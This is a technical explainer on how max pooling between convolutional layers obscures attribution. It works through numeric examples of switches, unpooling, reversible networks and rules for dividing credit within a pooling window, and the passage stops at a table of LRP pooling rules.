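# Why max pooling between convolutional layers makes a network's output hard to trace to its input features

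## Convolution, max pooling and attribution methods

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model that slides filters (small sets of learned weights) over its input, most often an image, and builds its prediction from the responses. Many such networks, including most of the well-known image classifiers of the early 2010s, have max pooling layers between their convolutional layers. Max pooling takes small windows of the grid of responses and keeps only the largest value in each. Researchers who want to know which input features produced an output, and through which filters, often use an attribution method, which scores each input feature (each pixel, say) for its contribution to that output. If the network uses max pooling, they also have to consider how pooling affects the answer, because it discards most of the values it receives.

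### Filters, feature maps and receptive fields

A filter, or kernel, is a small set of weights that a convolutional layer slides over its input. At each position, the layer multiplies the weights by the input values beneath them and adds up the products, usually together with a constant called the bias. The sums from all positions make up the filter's feature map. The filter moves in two directions over an image but only one over a row of pixels, a sound recording or a sentence, where the arithmetic is easier to follow.

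Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses the filter (1, −1), which subtracts from each value its right-hand neighbour. The response is zero where neighbours are equal, positive where the values drop and negative where they rise, so the filter detects edges. Such weights can be learned. In the chapter's example, a filter of the same size starts from random weights and, given only the input and the desired feature map, reaches roughly (1.04, −0.93) after ten training steps.

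Here is what the filter does to a row of nine numbers, with the steps that usually follow it:

| Step | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 2, 5, 1, 1, 4, 3, 0, 0, 6 |
| Feature map of the filter (1, −1) | −3, 4, 0, −3, 1, 3, 0, −6 |
| After ReLU | 0, 4, 0, 0, 1, 3, 0, 0 |
| Max pooling, window 2, stride 2 | 4, 0, 3, 0 |
| Average pooling, window 2, stride 2 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). In the example, it removes the rises and leaves the drops. The stride is the number of positions a filter or pooling window moves at each step. The filter above has stride 1, and the pooling windows have stride 2, so the pooling windows do not overlap. Without padding (extra values added to the ends of the input), a window of width k and stride s produces ⌊(n − k)/s⌋ + 1 outputs from an input of length n.

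The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input that can affect it. Each response of the filter depends on two inputs, and each pooled value on three. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general rule for a plain stack of layers, in which pooling counts as a layer like any other. If layer l has a window of width kₗ and stride sₗ, one value in the last map has a receptive field of

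r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

For the bottom layer, the product of strides is 1. Two convolutions of width 2, stacked directly, reach three inputs. With the example's pooling layer between them, they reach five, because its stride doubles the reach of everything above it. In VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, one position in the last feature map has a receptive field 212 pixels wide, and the fields of neighbouring positions lie 32 pixels apart. The receptive field is a loose bound on where a response came from. Araujo and colleagues point out that pixels near its centre have more paths to the unit and generally weigh more than those at the edge.

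### Pooling

Write x(q) for the values of a feature map and Ω(p) for the window that belongs to output position p. Max pooling then computes

y(p) = max of x(q) over all q in Ω(p)

and average pooling replaces the maximum by the mean. The table shows how differently the two operations treat a window. The pairs (0, 4) and (1, 3) have the same mean, 2, and average pooling makes them indistinguishable; max pooling returns 4 and 3. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, put pooling into one general formula: raise the absolute values in the window to the power p, add them up and take the p-th root. As p grows the largest value dominates, and in the limit the result is max pooling. With p = 1 and no negative values, the formula gives the plain sum, which is average pooling up to a constant factor.

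Pooling has no weights to learn. It treats each feature map separately, so it never mixes one filter's responses with another's. The next convolutional layer mixes them by combining the pooled maps of all the filters below it.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes what was then the standard order within a layer: convolution, ReLU, then optionally max pooling and a normalisation step. The first layer of the paper's network has 96 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, which move over a 224 × 224 image with stride 2. Max pooling over 3 × 3 regions, also with stride 2, leaves 96 feature maps of 55 × 55. The maps measure 6 × 6 by the end of the convolutional part. The pooling windows overlap because they are wider than their stride, so one large response can be the maximum in several of them.

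Designers used pooling to shrink the maps, which reduces computation in later layers, and to widen receptive fields, which lets those layers respond to whole objects. Springenberg and colleagues add that pooling might make training easier because it handles each feature map separately. The oldest reason is tolerance to small shifts. Moving the 4 in the example one place left would keep it in the same window and leave the pooled map unchanged, but moving it one place right would put it in the next window and move the pooled response to the next cell. Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* works through the same case on a 4 × 4 map and concludes that a one-pixel shift leaves the pooled output unchanged for half of the starting columns. Pooling therefore tolerates some small shifts, which is much weaker than invariance. The chapter traces the idea to Fukushima's Neocognitron of 1980, a layered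 network in which some cells fired if a feature appeared anywhere nearby. Many modern networks shrink their maps with stride-2 convolutions instead, and researchers disagree about how much pooling itself improves accuracy.

### Pooling once at the end

Global pooling uses the whole feature map as its window and returns one number per filter. In the example, global max pooling gives 4 and global average pooling gives 1. *Network In Network* (2013) introduced global average pooling after the last convolutional layer to replace the fully connected layers previously used there, which tended to overfit. The network had one final feature map per category, so each map could be read as showing where the evidence for its category was.

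A single max pooling step after the last convolutional layer makes tracing only slightly harder. *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) studies networks with one convolutional layer, one global max pooling step and one linear layer. Each pooled value comes from one identifiable phrase of two to four consecutive words, and a phrase that does not give any filter its maximum has no influence on the decision. Because each filter is linear, its score for a phrase is the exact sum of the contributions of the individual words. In a model of product reviews, one filter gives "poorly designed junk" a score of 7.31, of which 5.47 comes from "poorly", 0.97 from "designed" and 0.87 from "junk".

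Even so, the phrase that max pooling selects may not have mattered to the prediction, since some phrases are selected only because nothing else in the text scored higher. Jacovi and colleagues set a threshold for each filter in a film review classifier and discarded the pooled values below it. This removed about 44% of the values, and the model's accuracy rose slightly.

Global average pooling allows an exact split as well. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, start from a class score S that is a weighted sum of the pooled maps. If fₖ(i) is the value of map k at position i, and wₖ the weight of that map for the class, then

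S = Σₖ wₖ Σᵢ fₖ(i) = Σᵢ ( Σₖ wₖ fₖ(i) )

up to a bias and a constant factor. The expression in brackets is the contribution of position i, and these contributions together form the class activation map. Zhou and colleagues also trained one architecture, GoogLeNet, with each kind of global pooling. Classification errors were close (35.0% with the average, 35.6% with the maximum), but the maps from the average-pooled version located objects somewhat better, with a top-5 error of 43.0% against 45.3%. Their explanation is that under a maximum only the most telling spot affects the score, so training gives the network no reason to respond to the rest of the object. The difference is modest and comes from a single architecture.

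A class activation map is exact only at the last feature maps, which form a 14 × 14 grid in that network. Zhou and colleagues enlarge this grid to the size of the image, which leaves the layers between the pixels and the grid unexplained, including the earlier pooling layers.

This is the main reason the output is hard to trace. Suppose a second filter slides over the pooled map (4, 0, 3, 0). It receives the 4 but not the position the 4 came from, which can't be recovered from the pooled map alone. In a real network, the second filter adds up values from dozens of such maps, another pooling layer picks the largest of the sums, and a third layer of filters processes the result. A response near the top therefore depends on which values were selected at each pooling layer below it, and those selections vary with the input.

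### Attribution methods

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the usual definition of an attribution method. A network takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_N) and produces an output S, such as the score of one class. An attribution method returns N numbers R₁, …, R_N, where Rᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to S. These numbers, arranged in the shape of the input, form an attribution map, which is usually drawn as a heatmap.

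Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every local additive method defines a feature's "contribution" through assumptions, for instance about what it means for a feature to be absent or how to divide a quantity among units. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some of the disagreement between attribution maps would therefore remain in a network without pooling.

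One family of methods passes a signal backwards from the output to the input. The simplest signal is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each input value. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximates the class score near an image I by a linear function, S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w is the gradient at that image. Its saliency map shows the absolute value of w at each pixel, or the largest of the three absolute values if the image is in colour. The map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel, but not whether increasing the pixel's value would raise or lower the score. Gradient × input multiplies each derivative by the input value and keeps the sign. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, often all zeros, to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between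 the two inputs. The resulting scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for those two inputs.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, starts from the output score and divides it among the units below, layer by layer. In its basic form, unit k with relevance Rₖ passes to unit i the share

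Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ

where aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ the weight between the two. The shares add up to Rₖ, so the total stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation. Bach and colleagues stress that they define LRP by constraints of this kind, and that different rules can satisfy them. Conservation alone does not determine how to divide the score of a pooled value among the positions in its window.

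If the output is the first pooled value in the example, 4, it equals the second input minus the third, 5 − 1. The gradient is 1 for the second input, −1 for the third and 0 for the others. The saliency map shows 1 for both the second and third inputs. Gradient × input gives them 5 and −1, as does LRP if the pooling step passes the whole score to the position of the maximum.

The other family, perturbation methods, changes the input and measures how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position, a technique now called occlusion. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and if a ball in the picture was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball". Occlusion measures the effect of each patch directly, but the network has to run again for every patch.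 Ancona and colleagues note that perturbation methods can take hours for a single image and that patch size strongly influences the resulting map.

Occlusion only runs the network forwards, so it needs no rule for passing backwards through a pooling layer, but pooling still affects its scores. Setting the second input of the example to zero lowers the filter's response at the position of the original maximum from 4 to 0. It also raises the response one place to the left from 0 to 2, which becomes the window's new maximum. The output therefore drops by 2, whereas gradient × input gave that input a score of 5. Without the pooling layer the output would have dropped by 4, so ReLU accounts for one unit of the gap and pooling for the other two.

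To choose between maps that differ like this, researchers test their faithfulness, which is how well the scores match the changes in output when the scored features are removed or inserted. A deletion curve tracks the output as researchers remove features from highest score to lowest, and an insertion curve tracks it as they put the features back in the same order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve, so a higher number is better. The result depends on what replaces a removed feature. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice can change which attribution method scores best, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* therefore uses two kinds of replacement. In the nine-number example, replacing the second input with 1 instead of 0 makes the output drop by 3 instead of 2.

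## What max pooling discards and what recorded positions restore

Max pooling has no inverse, because different feature maps can produce the same pooled map. With windows of two, (1, 3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0, 2) both become (3, 2). The two peaks are next to each other in the first map and three positions apart in the second, but a filter in the next layer receives (3, 2) in both cases and gives the same response.

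### The maps behind one pooled map

A map (a, b, c, d) pools to (3, 2) whenever max(a, b) = 3 and max(c, d) = 2. One value in the left-hand pair must be 3, and the other can be anything up to 3. The right-hand pair works the same way with 2. Leaving ties aside, the peaks can have four arrangements:

| Position of the 3 | Position of the 2 | Example | Distance between the peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
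| 1 | 3 | (3, 1, 2, 0) | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | (3, 1, 0, 2) | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | (1, 3, 2, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | (1, 3, 0, 2) | 2 |

The pooled map is consistent with a distance of 1, 2 or 3, so no later layer can recover the distance from this map alone. Pooling also discards the smaller value in each window. A record of the positions would identify which row of the table applies but would not restore the smaller values.

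Max pooling loses nothing when its output is zero. After ReLU no value is negative, so a zero output means that the whole window was zero. This is common in deep layers. Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that 7.3% of values in VGG-16 were non-zero just before the last pooling layer and 13.1% just after it, so about 87% of the windows there contained only zeros. Pooling can discard non-zero values only in the remaining windows. With four values to a window, these percentages imply that the last pooling layer drops about 55% of the non-zero values that reach it. The same calculation gives 71% for the first pooling layer.

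### How the loss grows with depth

A 2 × 2 window has four positions, so discarding which one held the maximum loses up to 2 bits. VGG-16 has five such pooling layers, so each cell of its final 7 × 7 map has 2⁵ × 2⁵ = 32 × 32 = 1,024 candidate positions behind it, or 10 bits. Identifying one pixel in a 224 × 224 image takes about 15.6 bits, and the final cell's position supplies only 5.6 of them. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (King, Mixon and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes pooling as keeping coarse information about where a response occurred and discarding its precise location within each region.

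The count of 1,024 accounts only for pooling. With the convolutions included, the cell's receptive field is 212 pixels wide. Across all its pooling layers and feature maps, VGG-16 makes about 1.5 million selections for a single image.

Other feature maps can restore some of the lost information. Suppose another filter detects the same pattern one place to the side, so that its pooling windows divide the row at different points. The map (1, 3, 2, 0) then falls into the windows (1), (3, 2) and (0), which pool to (1, 3, 0), while (3, 1, 0, 2) pools to (3, 1, 2). The two pooled maps together distinguish inputs that the original filter's pooled map alone could not.

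Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013) proved in *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations* that if an input has N numbers and a layer of random filters has at least 4N pools, then with probability 1 the pooled values determine the input up to its sign. The sign is lost because their version pools absolute values, without ReLU. The result holds for pools of any size, though the size affects how stable the recovery is. In their experiments, they reduced images of handwritten digits to 100 numbers each and reconstructed them exactly from 130 pooled values, using an iterative search that started from similar digits in a training set. Max pooling was about as hard to invert as average pooling.

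The first pooling layer of VGG-16 outputs 802,816 values, more than five times the 150,528 values in the input image. Although the theorem does not cover learned filters or ReLU, it makes it plausible that much of the positional information survives in this layer's output, spread over many maps. The last pooling layer outputs only 25,088 values, a sixth as many as the image contains. Any continuous function that maps all possible images to so few values must give some different images the same output.

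### The route for a known input

The pooled map does not contain the positions of the maxima, but the forward pass can record these positions, called switches, for a particular input. Each switch identifies the response in the window that became the pooled value. Unless there is a tie, the derivative of the pooled value is 1 with respect to that response and 0 with respect to the others, so the pooled value can be traced back through the window exactly for that input.

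A network with two convolutional layers and one pooling layer between them shows what this means for tracing. Leaving biases aside, its output is

f(x) = W₂ · S(x) · D(x) · W₁ · x

W₁ and W₂ are the two convolutions, written as matrices. D(x) is the ReLU mask, a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros that sets negative responses to zero. S(x) has one row per pooling window, with a single 1 in the column of that window's largest value.

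In the nine-number example of the previous section, the input (2, 5, 1, 1, 4, 3, 0, 0, 6) gave the pooled map (4, 0, 3, 0). The 4 came from position 2 of the feature map and the 3 from position 6, so S(x) has a 1 in column 2 of its first row and in column 6 of its third. The other two windows contain only zeros, and their switches make no difference. Let a filter with weights (2, 1, −1) read the first three pooled values. Its response is 2 · 4 + 0 − 3 = 5. Multiplying the matrices gives the weights of this response on the original input:

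(0, 2, −2, 0, 0, −1, 1, 0, 0)

Multiplying these weights by the nine inputs and adding the results again gives 5. For this input, the deep filter therefore acts as a linear filter, and its weights show exactly how it uses each number.

The weights hold only while the winners and the ReLU mask stay the same. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, show that this form extends to a large class of deep networks, including convolutional ones with ReLU and max pooling. For a given input, the output is a linear function of that input plus a constant, and they interpret the weights as a template that the network builds for that input. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) describes the same fact geometrically, with the network dividing the space of possible inputs into flat-sided tiles that each have their own matrix and constant.

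A first-layer filter can be drawn as a small picture because its weights apply to every image. No fixed set of weights links a filter above a max pooling layer to the input, because the link depends on the switches, which record where the maximum was in each pooling region. The filter has a different picture for each combination of switch positions, and with 1.5 million switches, two photographs are very unlikely to share a combination.

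Average pooling replaces S(x) with a constant matrix, whose rows contain ½ and ½ for windows of two. The weights of a deep filter still depend on the input, but only through D(x). Downsampling by stride alone also has a constant S. Springenberg and colleagues point out that a larger stride amounts to pooling that always keeps the top-left response. In the example, it would keep positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 and return (0, 0, 1, 0), losing both large responses. This is a much worse summary of the feature map than max pooling gives, but the position each value came from is known in advance. Max pooling makes the route hard to trace because its choice of which values to keep depends on the input, and discarding values would not be enough to do this on its own.

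### When the winner changes

An exact route for one input can be a poor guide to an input right beside it. Take the third pooled value of the example, which is the largest of x₅ − x₆, x₆ − x₇ and 0. Keep x₅ = 4 and x₇ = 0, and let x₆ fall from 2.01 to 1.99:

| | x₆ = 2.01 | x₆ = 1.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in the window | 1.99, 2.01 | 2.01, 1.99 |
| Pooled value | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| Gradient for x₅, x₆, x₇ | 0, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 0 |
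| Gradient × input for x₅, x₆, x₇ | 0, 2.01, 0 | 4, −1.99, 0 |

The pooled value is the same in both columns, so nothing above this layer changes, but the explanation does. The score of x₅ rises from 0 to 4, although x₅ itself did not change, and the score of x₆ goes from positive to negative. Each column correctly describes the function at its own input.

With average pooling, the value would be (x₅ − x₇)/2 = 2 at both inputs, with the same gradient of ½, 0 and −½. The gradient would jump only when x₆ fell below zero and ReLU cut off one of the responses. A response has just reached zero when ReLU cuts it off, so no credit is lost at the level of the feature map. With max pooling, when a different response becomes the largest, credit for the entire pooled value moves from one position to another, however large that value is.

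Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, criticize both operations because small changes in the input can abruptly remove or restore whole components of an explanation. Their method leaves the forward computation unchanged but replaces the hard choice of a maximum with a softer one in the backward pass. This is one of several rules for sharing credit among the inputs in a pooling window.

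### Switches and unpooling

Zeiler and Fergus turned the recorded positions into a tool for looking inside a trained network. Their deconvnet is a second network that runs the layers of the original in reverse. They first pass an image forwards and store the switches of every pooling layer. Then they choose one activation, set all others in its layer to zero, and repeat three steps until they reach the pixels:

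1. Unpooling puts each value back at the position that its switch records and fills the rest of the window with zeros.
2. Rectification applies ReLU to the result, because the original feature maps contained no negative values.
3. Filtering applies the transposed filters, which in practice means flipping each filter vertically and horizontally.

Unpooling the whole pooled map (4, 0, 3, 0) gives (0, 4, 0, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0). The map before pooling was (0, 4, 0, 0, 1, 3, 0, 0). Both peaks are back in place, but the 1 pooled with the 3 has become 0, which is why Zeiler and Fergus call unpooling an approximate inverse. Gilbert and colleagues split max pooling into two operations. The first sets every value except the maximum in each region to zero, and the second shrinks the map. Unpooling undoes only the shrinking, which in matrix terms means multiplying by the transpose of S(x).

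The transposed filter then turns the unpooled map into (0, 4, −4, 0, 0, 3, −3, 0, 0), which marks the two drops that the filter detected and pooling kept. This differs from the original input, (2, 5, 1, 1, 4, 3, 0, 0, 6), and has no trace of the rise to 6 at the end.

Without switches, the deconvnet would have to put each value at an arbitrary place in its window, and after several layers the parts of a pattern would no longer fit together. Switches give the reconstruction the layout of the image. Zeiler and Fergus note that switch settings are specific to one input, so the reconstruction from a single activation resembles a small piece of that input, though this resemblance doesn't establish that it explains the prediction. Later attribution methods also use switches. In *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021) train a separate inverse for each convolutional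 and fully connected layer to reconstruct that layer's input, but for max pooling they reuse the recorded switches and train nothing.

### Rebuilding images with and without positions

One can measure how much the positions matter by trying to rebuild an image from a network's activations. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, did this without switches by training a decoder network to predict the image from the activations of one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. To enlarge a map, the decoder always puts each value in the top-left corner of a 2 × 2 block.

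The decoder was trained to minimise squared error, so its best output is the average of all natural images that could have produced the activations. This average is blurred where those images differ. The same happens with the pooled map (3, 2). If the four example maps in the first table are equally likely, their average is (2, 2, 1, 1), and both peaks disappear.

The reconstructions from AlexNet's convolutional layers looked much like the input but lost more fine detail with each layer. Colours and the rough positions of objects survived even in reconstructions from the 1,000 class scores. Dosovitskiy and Brox also retrained AlexNet together with the decoder, for reconstruction instead of classification. The decoder could then rebuild the image almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer, even though the network still had its pooling layers. Fine positions can therefore pass through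 max pooling if the filters encode them in the pooled values, as the theorem of Bruna and colleagues would suggest. Filters trained for classification encode much less of this detail.

In *Augmenting Supervised Neural Networks with Unsupervised Objectives for Large-scale Image Classification*, Zhang, Lee and Lee (2016) wanted to separate the information lost in pooling from the information lost in the filters. They kept AlexNet's weights fixed and gave the decoder the true switches, the recorded positions of the maxima. Reconstructions from every layer, including the class scores, were almost visually perfect, with only slight changes in contrast and colour. For VGG-16, they trained decoders with the true switches and decoders that put each pooled value at a fixed position. Images from the higher layers were blurry with fixed positions, but the decoder with true switches recovered the shapes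 of objects even from the last pooling layer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the activations preserve nearly all the information in the image except the local positions lost in pooling.

That conclusion overstates what the activations contribute, because the switches themselves describe the image in detail. A 224 × 224 colour image takes about 1.2 million bits to store uncompressed. VGG-16's switches can carry up to 3 million bits, although windows that contain only zeros contribute nothing. A decoder that receives 1,000 class scores and all the switches therefore gets most of its information about the image from the switches.

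An experiment by Gilbert and colleagues supports this reading. They gave a decoder the true switches but replaced the activations of VGG-16's fourth pooling layer with random numbers. The output was very noisy, but the shapes of objects were still partly visible. Its relative error was 0.436, compared with 0.379 when they used estimates of the real activations, obtained by passing the activations through the next layer's filters and back. At the third pooling layer the gap was much wider, 0.652 against 0.326, so the activation values matter too. Gilbert and colleagues note that no mathematical model has yet captured the information in the switches.

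Their theory says pooling should do little damage if the input is a sum of filter patterns, with at most one copy of each pattern in a pooling region, and the filters barely distort the lengths of such sums. Non-maximum responses then carry little information of their own, and the error of reconstructing the input from one layer has an upper bound. On synthetic signals that fit these assumptions, the relative error was about 0.1 to 0.2. Trained filters fit them less well because many of them closely resemble each other.

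### Downsampling that keeps every value

A network can also shrink its maps without discarding any values. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, replaced max pooling with an operation that moves neighbouring values into separate channels, which are the feature maps stacked at one layer. With windows of two, (1, 3, 2, 0) becomes the two channels (1, 2) and (3, 0), while (3, 1, 0, 2) becomes (3, 0) and (1, 2), so two maps that max pooling would make identical remain distinct. For images with 2 × 2 windows, *Training Generative Reversible Networks* (2018) describes the operation as moving four shifted checkerboard patterns into four channels.

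The layers between these steps must also be reversible. An i-RevNet block splits its values into two halves, u and v, and outputs v and u + F(v), where F consists of convolutions, normalisation and ReLUs. Since v is in the output, one can compute F(v) again and subtract it to recover u, so F itself needs no inverse. Before the final averaging, the fully reversible version reduces the map from 224 to 7 pixels a side but still holds 150,528 numbers, as many as the image.

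Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared them with ResNet, a standard classifier, and RevNet, a partly reversible variant of it that still uses max pooling. The error is the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong:

| Network | Error | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet | 25.2% | 28 million |
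| i-RevNet, fully reversible | 26.7% | 29 million |
| i-RevNet, wider version | 24.7% | 181 million |

A network can therefore reach good accuracy on ImageNet without discarding information before its last step. At equal size, the reversible network was 1.5 percentage points less accurate than RevNet, and closing the gap took about six times as many weights.

In *Reversible designs for extreme memory cost reduction of CNN training*, Hascoet, Febvre and colleagues (2019) object that stacking drastically increases the number of channels, and that the number of weights grows with the square of the number of channels. They were interested in reversible networks because training them takes less memory. The computer can recalculate a layer's input instead of storing it, but max pooling prevents this. Each 2 × 2 stacking step multiplies the channels by four, so 32 channels become 2,048 after three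 steps. A single layer of 3 × 3 filters with 2,048 input and 2,048 output channels has almost 38 million weights, more than the whole of ResNet in the table.

*iUNets* (2020) makes the rearrangement learnable with a strided convolution whose matrix is orthogonal, so multiplying by the transpose undoes the convolution exactly. Plain stacking is the special case in which each filter copies one pixel.

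Both operations replace S(x) with a matrix that is the same for every input, which removes winner flips. The ReLUs inside F still switch on and off, so a deep filter's weights on the pixels still depend on the input. Rebuilding the image from a layer also doesn't show how much each pixel contributed to the class score. Known switches let us trace those contributions more directly in a max-pooled network, at least for the input that produced them, even though we couldn't rebuild the image from the pooled values alone.

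## How attribution methods divide credit within a pooling window

Recorded switches identify the response that became the pooled value, but they do not settle how much credit it deserves. Take a window with the responses 5, 4.9, 0 and 0. Max pooling returns 5 and discards the 4.9. Without the 5, however, the pooled value would have been 4.9, which is almost the same. Depending on the method, the 4.9 gets anything from no credit to almost half:

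| Method | Credit for 5, 4.9, 0, 0 | Total | What the scores measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Effect of a tiny change in each response, per unit of change |
| Winner-take-all LRP | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | Which response the pooling layer passed on |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | Which response drove the output as the whole window grew from zero |
| Proportional sharing | 2.53, 2.47, 0, 0 | 5 | Size of each response relative to the others |
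| Shapley values from zero | 2.55, 2.45, 0, 0 | 5 | Average gain from adding each response, over all orders of adding them |
| Removing one value at a time | 0.1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | Loss when one response disappears and the others stay |

These scores apply to the four responses in the window, so a method that works backwards still has to pass them through the filters below to the pixels.

### Deriving the scores

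Raising the 5 slightly raises the pooled value by the same amount, and slight changes to the other responses have no effect, so the gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0). The gradient would be the same if the largest response were 500. Ancona and colleagues call such scores local, because they describe only tiny changes around the input. Global scores describe a feature's effect relative to a baseline, so they depend on the feature's size. Multiplying the gradient by the responses gives the global scores (5, 0, 0, 0).

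LRP produces the same numbers by a different calculation. *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models* (Yu, Franzen and colleagues, 2024) treats pooling as a convolution, whose weights for max pooling differ for each input. For this window the weights are (1, 0, 0, 0), so the basic LRP rule assigns the whole 5 to the largest value and nothing to the others.

Integrated gradients moves the whole window along a straight line from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (5, 4.9, 0, 0). A fraction α of the way along, the two large responses are 5α and 4.9α. The first is always larger, so the gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0) throughout, and multiplying by the responses gives (5, 0, 0, 0) again. Integrated gradients from a black image also equals gradient × input for a whole network of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling if the network has no biases, because dimming the image shrinks every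 response by the same factor and doesn't change which response is largest in each window. With biases, the largest response can change along the path.

Removing the 5 lowers the maximum to 4.9, a loss of 0.1, and removing any other value leaves the maximum unchanged. Ancona and colleagues show that a removal score, like an integrated gradients score, is an input value times an average gradient, but with only that value changing. As the first response rises from 0 to 5 with the 4.9 held fixed, the pooled value doesn't change until the response passes 4.9. The gradient is therefore 0 for the first 98% of the way and 1 for the last 2%, which gives a score of 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. Integrated gradients uses the same function and zero baseline, but its score for the 5 is 50 times larger because it raises the 4.9 from zero along with the 5.

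Proportional sharing divides the pooled value according to the sizes of the responses: 5 × 5/9.9 ≈ 2.53 and 5 × 4.9/9.9 ≈ 2.47.

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Start with every response at zero, put the responses back one at a time, and note how much each one raises the maximum. Then average over all possible orders. The two zeros never raise it, so only the order of the 5 and the 4.9 matters. If the 5 comes first, it adds 5 and the 4.9 adds nothing. If the 4.9 comes first, it adds 4.9 and the 5 adds the remaining 0.1. The averages are

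(5 + 0.1)/2 = 2.55 and (0 + 4.9)/2 = 2.45

Shapley values for a maximum can be calculated without listing every order in which the responses could be added. The shortcut divides the pooled value into slices at the height of each response and splits each slice equally among the responses that reach it. With responses of 5 and 4.9, each gets 2.45 from the slice up to 4.9, and the 5 also gets the last 0.1. Economists use the same rule to share the cost of a runway among aircraft that need different lengths. With a third response of 2, the window (5, 4.9, 2, 0) gets credits of about (2.22, 2.12, 0.67, 0), while proportional sharing gives about (2.10, 2.06, 0.84, 0).

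Four of the six methods give scores that add up to 5, the difference between the pooled value of the actual window and that of an all-zero window. Ancona and colleagues call this property completeness and note that many researchers consider it desirable, but methods that satisfy it can evidently still divide the credit very differently.

### The runner-up that winner-take-all hides

Winner-take-all attribution gives the windows (5, 4.9, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 0, 0) the same scores. Without the 5, the pooled value would be 4.9 in the first window and 0 in the second. The scores would be the same for any smaller values beside the 5, so the attribution map cannot show whether another value could have nearly replaced it.

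How a method divides credit matters most to someone who reads the map as a prediction of what would happen if part of the input were missing. Suppose the two largest values in a pooling window are 5 and 4.9, and the next layer multiplies the pooled value by 2. Winner-take-all LRP credits the 5 with all 10 points of the output, but deleting it lowers the output by only 0.2, because the 4.9 takes its place. The score of 10 correctly reflects which value the network used, but it is 50 times too high as an estimate of the effect of deletion.

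Removing one value at a time has the opposite defect. The scores add up to only 0.1, as if the window hardly mattered, although removing both large responses together would lower the output by 5. Shapley values avoid both errors by giving the two responses nearly equal credit. But a unit that added two inputs of 2.55 and 2.45 would produce the same Shapley values, even though removing either input would then remove about half of the output. One number per response therefore cannot show whether the responses are substitutes or work together. The winner's value of 5 and its lead of 0.1 over the runner-up describe this window better, and both are available from the forward pass.

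Removing the winner's feature from the image can remove the runner-up too. If a 3 × 3 filter moves one pixel between the winner and the runner-up, the two responses share six of their nine pixels. Often both respond to the same edge, so covering the edge removes both. Winner-take-all attribution then hides little, because the credit lands on nearly the same pixels either way. The redundancy is more serious when the window is large. In the text classifiers of Jacovi and colleagues, which pool over the whole text, the runner-up may be a separate phrase many words away. If a review complains twice in different words, max pooling keeps only a complaint filter's response to the stronger phrase, and the weaker phrase gets no credit from that filter, even though its response would be used if the stronger phrase were deleted.

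### LRP rules for a pooling window

LRP itself does not require winner-take-all. Let R be the relevance that arrives at the pooled value and x₁, …, xₙ the responses in the window. The main options are:

| Rule | Share of response i |
|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | R if i is the recorded winner, otherwise 0 |
| Equal splitting of ties | R/N if xᵢ is one of N equal maxima, otherwise 0 |
| Softmax-weighted sharing | R · exp(βxᵢ) / Σₖ exp(βxₖ) |
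| Power sharing | R · xᵢᵖ / Σₖ xₖᵖ |

Proportional sharing is power sharing with p = 1.

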